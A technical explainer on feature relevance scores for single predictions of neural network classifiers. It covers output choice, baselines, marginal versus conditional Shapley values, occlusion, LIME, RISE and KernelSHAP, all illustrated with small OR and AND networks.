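# Feature relevance scores for individual predictions of neural network classifiers

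## What a relevance score measures and what must be fixed first

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label a photograph of a bird "waterbird" or "landbird", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". A neural network classifier does this with layers of simple arithmetic, and the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on examples. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of one pixel, a code for one word, or the value in one column of a table, such as age or income. The output is usually one number per class, and the prediction is the class with the largest number.

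A relevance score measures how much one feature mattered to one such prediction. The list of these scores for an input is its attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, refer to dozens of methods for producing attributions and cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same features was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of this disagreement is not due to error, but to designers giving different answers to several questions that must be settled before a score can be computed.

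This report is about explaining single predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call this local interpretability and give one patient's diagnosis as an example. Global interpretability concerns a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Local and global explanations can differ even in a very small network.

### Two networks small enough to check by hand

The networks below take three features, each between 0 and 1, and the example input is x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.4). Each network has a single output and predicts class 1 when that output is at least 0.5. The function ReLU(a), a standard building block of modern networks, equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise.

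The OR network computes the larger of the first two features:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

At the input this gives 0.9 + ReLU(−0.1) = 0.9. The AND network computes the smaller:

$$\min(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

This gives 0.9 − ReLU(0.1) = 0.8. Both predict class 1. The names come from logic. If features could only be 0 or 1, the maximum would be 1 when at least one feature is 1, and the minimum would be 1 only when both are.

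Neither formula contains $x_3$, so a method that gives $x_3$ a nonzero score is measuring something besides the network's use of its inputs. The formulas also treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ alike, so their global importance scores over evenly spread inputs would be equal. But at this input, the OR score equals $x_1$ because $x_1$ is larger, and the AND score equals $x_2$ because $x_2$ is smaller.

### Which output

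The class score, written s(x), is the real-valued output for the class under explanation, at input x. For the OR and AND networks there is only one candidate. A typical classifier offers more. Its last layer produces raw numbers called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_n$, one per class, and a function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}}$$

The class probabilities are positive and add up to 1. In the notation of the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021), the class score can be either the logit or the probability. Published work often leaves the choice unclear, according to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024). In that benchmark's experiments, methods that build heatmaps from a network's internal activations tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while methods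 that add up gradients along a path did better on logits.

Explaining a logit is a problem because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits. For example, we can give the OR network two outputs, a logit of max($x_1$, $x_2$) for class 1 and a constant logit of 0.5 for class 0. The predictions are the same as before, and the probability of class 1 at the input is about 0.60. If we then add $x_3$ to both logits, the added term cancels in the softmax fraction, so the probabilities don't change for any input, but the class 1 logit now rises one for one with $x_3$. An explanation of the logit therefore has to credit $x_3$, even though an explanation of the probability does not.

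Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made the same change to VGG19, a well-known image classifier. They added to every logit ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, which left the probabilities unchanged. They then ran Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from gradients. Heatmaps computed from the logits moved to the top-left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze, while those computed from the probabilities did not move. Further training would not remove the added term, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which the term does not affect.

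That network is contrived, but the same common shift can be applied to any classifier with a softmax output without changing its predictions. *How to Probe* (2025) shows two equivalent final layers that give different attributions for the same class, "bighorn", and suggests this shift as a likely reason for puzzling explanations in ordinary classifiers.

One response is to explain probabilities, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) recommends for gradient-based methods. But probabilities near 1 change little when the pre-softmax scores change. With two classes, if the score of class 1 exceeds that of class 2 by 10, halving the difference to 5 lowers the probability of class 1 only from 0.99995 to 0.993. A feature responsible for half the difference then looks almost irrelevant.

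The margin, meaning the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival, avoids both problems. A shift common to all logits cancels in the subtraction, and the margin does not flatten. For heatmaps whose cells add up to the logit, Setpal and Liu (2026) prove in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that adding any one pattern to every class's heatmap leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's removes the pattern, and the differences are enough to compute the probability exactly.

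Using a margin also changes the question from "why this class?" to "why this class and not that one?". The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that a raw class score may respond positively to several classes. Fur, for example, might raise the scores of both "wolf" and "husky" without helping to separate them. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) splits each contribution to the margin into its effect on the predicted class and its effect on the rival class, which reveals such shared evidence. Someone has to choose the rival, however, and each choice gives a different attribution. For the OR and AND networks, the margin is the output minus 0.5, and subtracting a constant doesn't change any feature's effect.

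One can also explain the label alone. Setting $x_1$ to 0 in the OR network lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8, but the label is still class 1. In the AND network, the same change lowers the score to 0 and flips the label. Labels discard a lot of information, but explaining them is useful to people who want to know what would have changed a decision.

Another option that Covert and colleagues list is to score features by their effect on the loss, the measure of error used in training. This requires the true answer and shows whether a feature made the prediction more or less correct, which is different from whether it raised the model's score. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that, under the rules that define Shapley values (a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added), each output must have a separate attribution.

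### What counts as a feature, and how far it may move

An ordinary image has many thousands of pixels, too many for a reader to check each one's score. Users therefore often group pixels into regions, or word fragments into words. This grouping changes the relevance scores as well as how they are presented.

In the OR network, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the score by 0.1, and setting $x_2$ to 0 leaves it unchanged, since $x_1$ still supplies the maximum. Setting both to 0 lowers the score by the full 0.9. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are treated as two pixels, each therefore seems almost irrelevant, but if they are treated as one region, that region accounts for the whole score. In the AND network, setting either feature to 0 lowers the score by 0.8, and so does setting both to 0, so the single effects add up to twice the joint effect. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey want authors to report what they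 counted as a feature, and they warn against directly comparing scores for pixels, regions, words and word fragments.

How far a feature may move matters just as much. In the OR network, raising $x_2$ by 0.05 leaves the score unchanged, but raising it to 1 increases the score to 1, so $x_2$ has no local effect but does have an effect over a larger range. In the AND network, the predicted label also depends on this distance. If every feature may move by at most 0.2, no combination of moves takes the score below 0.6, and the prediction stays class 1. If features may move by 0.4, $x_2$ alone can drop to 0.4 and flip the prediction, while $x_1$ alone cannot, since it only gets down to 0.5. Anyone who reports that a feature "cannot change the prediction" has to state how far it may move and whether the other features were held fixed.

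### What "absent" means

Many methods measure relevance by removing features. But a network trained on three inputs needs a value for each, so the method has to substitute something for the missing feature.

Covert and colleagues found 26 methods that work by removing features, and described each by how it removes them, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarizes the results. Some methods replace a feature with a zero or a grey pixel. Others blur the image, which does not fully remove large shapes such as mountains. Still others fill the gap with a generative model, average over many replacement values, or train a separate network for every subset of features.

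All of these amount to choosing a value function v(S), the class score the model is taken to give when only the features in the set S are present. Three versions matter most. Write $x_S$ for the present features at their actual values and $\bar{S}$ for the absent ones. The single-baseline version takes the absent values from one reference input x′, the baseline:

$$v(S) = s(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

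The marginal version draws the absent values from the data, without regard to the values of the present features, and averages the score:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional version averages only over data that agree with the input on the present features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

In the marginal version the baseline is a whole distribution of inputs instead of a single one.

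Even with a single baseline, the choice of baseline can change the sign of the total credit the features share. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the AND score goes from 0 with nothing present to 0.8 with everything present, so the features share a credit of +0.8. With (1, 1, 1), the score with nothing present is already 1, so the features share a debit of 0.2. Both results are correct, because the input's values are high compared with all zeros and low compared with all ones. In images, the usual zero baseline is black, so a pixel that is already black can get no credit, because replacing it changes nothing. This is a problem for a class such as "raven", where the object itself is black.

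The marginal and conditional versions differ when features are correlated. Suppose half the inputs in the data are (0.9, 0.8, 0.4), the input to explain, and the other half are (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). Any one feature value then determines the other two. The table lists v(S) for both networks, with (0, 0, 0) as the single baseline.

| Features present | OR, single baseline | OR, marginal | OR, conditional | AND, single baseline | AND, marginal | AND, conditional |
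|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The networks do not use $x_3$, so adding it to the empty set does not change their scores under the single-baseline and marginal versions (see the row for $x_3$). Under the conditional version, adding it raises the OR score from 0.55 to 0.9, because knowing that $x_3 = 0.4$ is enough to infer the rest of the input and therefore the score.

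### Which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this result a defect. In their example, the model's output is just $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always both 0 or both 1 in the data. At the input (1, 1), the conditional version gives the unused $x_2$ a Shapley value of 1/4, and the marginal version gives it 0. They argue that an input's effect on the output is what happens when somebody sets that input by hand. Setting $x_1$ by hand doesn't change the distribution of the other inputs, so the marginal average describes this effect.

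Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) observed this effect on real data in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the trained model did not use seven of them. The conditional version still gave those seven features non-zero scores. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, in a fairness audit, such scores could suggest that a model relies on a protected attribute it ignores entirely.

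Conditional averages also have a practical weakness. When features are continuous, few data points share an exact value, so conditioning on one feature often leaves only the input itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features then receive equal credit, whatever the model does. The conditional columns of the table have this problem, with 0.9 or 0.8 in every row but the first. Smoothing helps, but nobody has a rule for how much to smooth. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard but acknowledges that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and must be approximated.

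*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, favours conditional averaging because marginal averaging evaluates the model at implausible combinations of features, where its output has little practical relevance. Covert and colleagues add that conditional averaging is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that the baseline and marginal versions put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) observes that the credit conditional averaging gives to correlated features can reveal hidden dependencies, which may help an auditor who suspects that postcode is a proxy for a protected attribute.

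Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, objects most strongly to conditioning, calling it fundamentally flawed. He shows that for two features, the conditional Shapley values equal the average of the values obtained by assuming that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and those obtained by assuming that $x_2$ causes $x_1$, although the only evidence for either assumption is a correlation. He also reports a compromise from Chen and colleagues, who would use marginal Shapley values to be "true to the model" and conditional ones to be "true to the data".

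The compromise seems about right, and "fundamentally flawed" seems too strong. The conditional version correctly answers what score to expect from someone who knows only $x_3$. But relevance to a network's prediction depends on what the network does with its inputs, so the correct relevance score for $x_3$ is zero, which the marginal and single-baseline versions give. Readers can't interpret "the Shapley value of $x_3$" without knowing the value function. Scores also depend on the reference data, even within one version. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) compares several baseline distributions for the same model and input and gets different scores from each.

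### Inputs unlike anything in training

The objection about implausible combinations applies to nearly every method that alters inputs. Filling in the marginal entries for $x_1$ in the table requires running the networks on (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), which takes its first value from one kind of input and the rest from the other. This combination does not occur in the data, so it is an off-distribution input, meaning an altered input unlike anything in training. In Rozenfeld's example, one feature is age and another is possession of a driving licence, and marginal averaging will eventually produce a licence holder under 16. A photograph with a black square in the middle is a similar case.

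This does no harm for the OR and AND networks, since their formulas are known and behave the same everywhere. But training a network adjusts its weights until the outputs are good on the training data, and does little to determine its outputs elsewhere. If the score drops sharply when a grey patch covers a dog's face, we can't tell from the drop alone whether the face mattered or whether grey patches simply disrupt the network whatever they cover.

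The gap can also be exploited. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, generate, so the attributions show no sign of the discrimination.

In principle, conditional averaging avoids inputs unlike the data, but it can credit features the model does not use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reports that methods that stay on the data are highly sensitive to correlation, and that two strongly correlated features may receive similar scores even when the model depends on only one. Using a single baseline does not avoid such inputs, because an all-black image is unlike most photographs, and so are its mixtures with the real input.

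### Three forms an answer can take

The most common output is a vector with one number per feature. Many methods require these numbers to add up to the network's score at the input minus its score at the baseline. For the OR network with a zero baseline, that total is 0.9, and the methods differ in how they divide it. A vector is easy to rank and to draw as a heatmap. But it reduces the whole table of v(S) to three numbers, so it cannot show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are substitutes in the OR network and complements in the AND network.

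A set of features shows this better. In the OR network, holding $x_1$ at 0.9 keeps the score at 0.9 or more whatever the other features do, so {$x_1$} is enough for class 1. {$x_2$} is also enough, because it keeps the score at 0.8 or more. In the AND network, neither feature is enough alone, so the set is {$x_1$, $x_2$}. A set doesn't show how relevant each feature is, and there may be more than one such set, as in the OR network. Not every method that returns a set guarantees that the set is enough. Several methods listed by Covert and colleagues look for a small set with a high v(S), and v(S) depends on the stand-in values for the features outside the set.

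The answer can also be a range of values. With $x_2$ and $x_3$ fixed, the AND network predicts class 1 for every $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1, and the OR network predicts it for every $x_1$ from 0 to 1. A narrow range means the prediction depends heavily on that feature, and the full range means that changing that feature alone cannot change the prediction. The range depends on the values of the other features, and $x_1$ has the full range in the OR network only because $x_2$ is at 0.8.

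### The model and the world

A relevance score describes the model. It carries no information about whether the model is right, or about what causes what outside it.

Setpal and Liu studied a network trained on pictures in which waterbirds appear by water and landbirds on land. On average, the background accounted for 46% of the prediction score. When they tested the network on birds in the wrong surroundings, accuracy fell from 98% to 41%, worse than random guessing. An accurate attribution for this network should give the water a high score. That score would reveal a fault in the network, but a reader who took it as evidence about what makes a bird a waterbird would learn something false. Whether the scores accurately describe the network, a property called faithfulness, has to be tested by experiment.

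How much causal language is permissible depends on whether it refers to the real object or to the network's input. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the real object, such as a person's actual income, from the number entered into the algorithm, though the two usually share a name. The number is a cause of the output in the sense that changing it can change the score. Sarpong and Commey are stricter and list "feature i caused the prediction" among the claims that no standard attribution method supports without further assumptions. They are right about scores based on correlations in the data. But when a score comes from changing inputs and rerunning the network, a narrow causal claim seems safe as long as it states the change, such as "setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the AND score by 0.8."

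They also reject the statement that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its relevance score, and the small networks support this. With a zero baseline, $x_2$ alone raises the OR score from 0 to 0.8, so a method that averages over subsets will give it positive relevance. But raising $x_2$ from 0.8 to 0.9 does not change the OR score.

Janzing and colleagues note that, in the real world, the attribute a model predicts may cause the features used to predict it. For example, if a network diagnoses an infection from a patient's temperature, temperature may rightly receive the highest relevance score. Lowering the recorded temperature would change the diagnosis but not the infection, which caused the patient's temperature to rise.

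## Scores from removing or altering features

The methods below all remove or alter features, run the network again and compare the class scores. They need only the network's outputs, not its weights, so they work on any classifier. Most of their computation consists of calls, each of which is one run of the network on one input.

The methods differ in what replaces a removed feature and in how they summarize the effects of many removals as one score per feature. Covert and colleagues note that these choices are independent, so a designer can combine any replacement with any summary. The worked examples use the OR and AND networks at (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) and replace removed features with zero unless stated otherwise, so that the scores differ only because of the summary.

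### One feature at a time

Occlusion replaces one feature with a fixed stand-in, leaves the others alone, and takes the drop in class score as the relevance score. If N is the set of all features, the score of feature i is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used occlusion to check whether an image classifier was finding the object or relying on its surroundings. The researchers slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the class probability at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible. In a photograph of a car, text on the car produced the strongest activity in a late layer, but the class probability depended most on the wheel, so strong activity inside a network does not reliably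 show what its output depends on.

Occlusion takes n + 1 calls to the network for n features. For images, the user has to choose the patch's size, its colour, and how far it moves each time. A 35 by 35 pixel patch has 36,100 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, or 361 if it moves ten pixels at a time. The patch size also changes the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

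Occlusion gives the single effects found earlier, (0.1, 0, 0) for the OR network and (0.8, 0.8, 0) for the AND network. Their totals, 0.1 and 1.6, miss the outputs of 0.9 and 0.8. To see why, write $z_i = 1$ if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The value functions are then

$$v_{OR} = 0.9z_1 + 0.8z_2 - 0.8z_1z_2, \qquad v_{AND} = 0.8z_1z_2$$

The product $z_1z_2$ is an interaction, a term that contributes only when both features are present. Removing either feature removes the whole term, so occlusion includes all of it in both features' scores. In the AND network, this counts the same 0.8 twice. In the OR network, the term is negative because the features duplicate each other, and counting it twice leaves the scores close to zero. $x_2$ gets a score of 0 even though on its own it would produce an output of 0.8.

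A zero score from occlusion means only that removing that feature alone doesn't change the network's output. Real inputs contain many near-duplicate features, such as neighbouring pixels or a word that occurs twice, and occlusion can give all of them a score of zero even when the network relies on the information they share.

### Averaging over replacement values

A grey square is only one possible stand-in. Prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008, still removes one feature at a time but tries many replacement values and averages the resulting probabilities. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted it to image networks. They remove a patch of pixels, fill it with random samples, average the class probability p over the samples, and compare the result with the original probability on a logarithmic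 scale:

$$\log_2\frac{p(c \mid x)}{1-p(c \mid x)} - \log_2\frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1-p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without patch i. A pixel's score is the average score of the patches that contain it. The logarithm avoids the flattening of probabilities near 1, so the fall from 0.99995 to 0.993 in the earlier example counts as about 7.2 on this scale.

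The samples can come from the same location in other images (marginal replacement) or from a model of how pixels depend on their neighbours (conditional replacement). Zintgraf and colleagues prefer conditional replacement because its maps concentrate more on the object. They acknowledge that a pixel then gets a high score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from the pixels around it.

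Conditional replacement can give every feature a score of zero, even when the network uses some of them. The data behind the earlier table contain only two different inputs. When relevance is measured on these data as the plain drop in score, marginal replacement gives (0.05, 0, 0) for OR and (0.35, 0.3, 0) for AND. Conditional replacement gives (0, 0, 0) for both networks, because any two features determine the third, so the replacement is always the original value.

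Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on a large image network. They still preferred patches of 10 by 10 pixels, because the signs of single-pixel scores were hard to interpret. With 10 samples per patch, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 462,000 calls to the network. One image took 20 to 70 minutes on the hardware of the time, depending on the network. The user chooses the patch size, the number of samples and the model that generates them. For conditional replacement, the user also chooses the size of the surrounding region.

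### Fitting a linear model to random removals

Removing several features at once can reveal duplicate features that single removals miss. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that does this. LIME first divides the input into parts a person can recognize, such as words or superpixels (patches of similar adjoining pixels). It then makes N altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed, and runs the network on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model g that predicts the network's score from which parts are present. The weights of g are the relevance scores.

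The general objective is to find the g that minimizes

$$L(s, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

L measures how badly g matches the network near x, and Ω penalizes complexity. For the linear version,

$$L = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(s(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros for present and absent parts, D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly a copy loses weight as it moves away from x. The penalty Ω is infinite if g uses more than K parts. Ribeiro and colleagues solve this approximately, by selecting K parts with Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fitting those K by least squares.

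The width σ has no natural value, but it strongly affects the scores. Suppose that all eight selections of the three features occur equally often, that K imposes no restriction, and that each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor. With a factor of 1, meaning no preference for nearby copies, LIME gives (0.5, 0.4, 0) for OR and (0.4, 0.4, 0) for AND. With a factor of 1/4, it gives (0.26, 0.16, 0) for OR and (0.64, 0.64, 0) for AND. As the factor approaches 0, the scores approach those of occlusion, so the choice of σ affects how much redundancy the scores hide.

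The fit can also be poor. With a factor of 1, the linear model for OR has a constant term of 0.2 and predicts 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1 at the input, where the network's output is 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the error of the fit on the samples and reporting it to the user. They also point out that scores for the chosen parts cannot explain some behaviour. For example, no single superpixel is responsible when a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

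LIME calls the classifier N times for each explanation. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest, but about 10 minutes to explain one of Inception, an image network. The user chooses the parts, the stand-in, N, D, σ and K.

Even with all these choices to make, LIME can find large faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A fault this large would probably show up under most LIME settings.

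### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without the linear model. They multiply the image by a random mask M, which keeps some pixels and darkens others, and define the score of a pixel as the average class score over the masks that keep it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\big]$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In practice, RISE adds up all the masks, each weighted by the class score it produced, and divides the sum by the number of masks times the probability of keeping a pixel. If each pixel were masked independently, there would be too many possible masks to sample well, and small scattered changes can disrupt a network's output. RISE therefore draws a coarse grid of ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, and shifts it by a random amount.

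In one test, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep may have been rare in the training data.

If masks keep each feature with probability 1/2, RISE gives (0.9, 0.85, 0.65) for OR and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for AND. The unused $x_3$ gets 0.65 in the OR network because keeping it doesn't change the average score over all masks, which is 0.65. Only differences between RISE scores are informative. Subtracting the average over all masks gives (0.25, 0.2, 0) for OR and (0.2, 0.2, 0) for AND, exactly half the scores that LIME gives with equal weights.

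Each mask requires one call to the network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. The user sets the number of masks, the grid size and the probability of keeping a cell. A coarse grid needs fewer masks but cannot pick out small objects.

### Shapley values

Occlusion removes each feature from the full input. One could equally start from the empty input and add each feature alone, which gives (0.9, 0.8, 0) for OR and (0, 0, 0) for AND. Adding features alone ignores interactions altogether. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a cooperative game should divide their winnings, average over all the positions in between. The Shapley value of feature i is

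$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature i adds when the features in set S are already present. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which the features before i are exactly those in S.

For the OR network, $x_3$ adds nothing, so only the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ matters. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 0.9 and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 0.8 and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.1. The averages are (0.5, 0.4, 0). In the AND network, whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ comes later adds 0.8, so the averages are (0.4, 0.4, 0).

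These totals are correct, 0.9 for OR and 0.8 for AND, and $x_2$ is no longer hidden in the OR network, because Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its features. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses this rule to compute Shapley values from a fitted polynomial. The OR network's interaction of −0.8 adds −0.4 to each feature's score, leaving 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for $x_2$. The AND network's interaction of 0.8 gives each feature 0.4.

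But the resulting Shapley values don't show whether features interacted. $x_2$ has a Shapley value of 0.4 in both networks, although deleting it leaves the OR output unchanged and lowers the AND output from 0.8 to 0. A third network, which computes $\frac{5}{9}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$, has no interactions but has the same output and Shapley values at this input as the OR network. Occlusion distinguishes these two networks, with scores of (0.5, 0.4, 0) for the linear network and (0.1, 0, 0) for OR. It seems worth computing both sets of scores, since occlusion takes only n + 1 calls to the network and a large gap between them reveals interactions.

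*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which popularized Shapley values for explaining predictions under the name SHAP, compared them with people's judgement. The study asked 52 people how to divide a profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The joint profit equalled the best individual result, $5. This is the OR network with different numbers, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed with Shapley values much better than with the other methods tested. This is good evidence that people find the division fair, but weaker evidence that it describes a network, since fairness doesn't apply to a network's features.

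### What each axiom excludes

The main argument for Shapley values is a theorem that, for a given v, they are the only scores that satisfy four axioms. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) lists these as efficiency, null player, symmetry and additivity.

- **Efficiency** requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). This excludes occlusion, with its totals of 0.1 and 1.6.
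- **Null player** requires a score of 0 for a feature that adds nothing to any set. This excludes raw RISE scores and also an equal split of the total, which would give $x_3$ a third of it.
- **Symmetry** requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither. This excludes using one fixed order. Adding $x_1$ before $x_2$ in the AND network would give (0, 0.8, 0).
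- **Additivity** requires that when two value functions are added, the scores add too.

Additivity is harder to motivate than the other three axioms. A rule that divides the correct total in proportion to the occlusion scores meets those three in the OR and AND examples but violates additivity. It gives (0.9, 0, 0) for OR and (0.4, 0.4, 0) for AND, which add up to (1.3, 0.4, 0). But max($x_1$, $x_2$) + min($x_1$, $x_2$) equals $x_1 + x_2$, for which the rule gives (0.9, 0.8, 0). The Shapley values for OR and AND, (0.5, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0), do add up to (0.9, 0.8, 0).

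Lundberg and Lee use different properties. Their local accuracy corresponds to efficiency, and missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets no credit. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall if the network changes so that the feature's contribution to every set rises or stays the same. They conclude that any other method that gives features additive scores must violate local accuracy or consistency. LIME with equal weights violates local accuracy because its model predicts 1.1 instead of 0.9.

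These axioms constrain how to divide $v$ but not how to choose it, so the unused $x_3$ is not a null player under the conditional value function. They also don't require a feature with a larger score to be more necessary to the prediction, a point that critics of Shapley values have emphasized.

### Turning the average into a regression

Exact Shapley values require v for every subset of features, which means $2^n$ values for n features. That is 8 for three features, about a million for 20, and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for an 8 by 8 grid of image regions. Faster exact methods exist for some models whose structure is known, such as decision trees. For the maximum of n inputs, Lundberg and Lee describe an exact method with a running time that grows as $n^2$. For general neural networks, the problem is #P-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

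KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to randomly chosen subsets, as LIME does. They proved which weights make the fit return Shapley values. The scores minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\,\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

subject to the condition that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). With three features, all six subsets in the sum have weight 1/3. In the OR network, the set {$x_1$} has value 0.9, which pulls $\phi_1$ towards 0.9. The complementary set {$x_2$, $x_3$} has value 0.8, which leaves 0.1 of the total and pulls $\phi_1$ towards 0.1. The best fit is halfway between, at 0.5. The other two pairs of complementary sets give 0.4 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$ in the same way.

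The user chooses the value function and the number m of subsets to evaluate. With a single baseline, evaluating each subset takes one call to the classifier. With the marginal value function, it takes one call per row of background data, so evaluating 2,000 subsets with 100 background rows takes 200,000 calls.

### Sampling error

When m is less than $2^n$, the scores depend on which subsets are sampled. Suppose one KernelSHAP run on the OR network evaluates only the three single features, and another only the three pairs. Solving the regression gives (0.63, 0.53, −0.27) for the first run and (0.37, 0.27, 0.27) for the second. The network does not use $x_3$, but its score is negative in the first run and positive in the second. Both sets of scores add up to 0.9, so a correct total does not show that the individual scores are accurate.

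Permutation sampling, an older method, draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds. The chance of ranking $x_2$ above $x_1$ in the OR network is about 38% with ten random orders and still about 10% with 100.

Repeating a run with new random choices and comparing the scores shows how large the sampling error is. Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times on two decision trees and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. KernelSHAP needed fewer calls to the model than earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy. LIME's values could differ significantly from the Shapley values, and more samples will not remove this difference because it comes from LIME's weights. Agreement between runs therefore shows only that the sampling error is small.

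Repeating the estimate can take a long time. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to compute exact Shapley values for some neural networks and used it to check the estimators. A single run was fast but did not show how large its error was. One hundred KernelSHAP runs on a network for classifying mushrooms took 346 seconds, while the exact computation took 25 seconds. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) instead estimates the variance by bootstrap, resampling the subsets a run has already evaluated.

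### Better estimators

The improvement that takes the least computation is to evaluate each sampled subset together with its complement, as in the hand calculation above. Musco and Witter found that this paired sampling cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Any value function is the sum of a part that is equal for a set and its complement and a part that has opposite signs for them. Shapley values depend only on the part with opposite signs, and pairing keeps the other part from affecting the fit. If no interaction involves more than two features, paired KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values once it has enough pairs to determine the fit.

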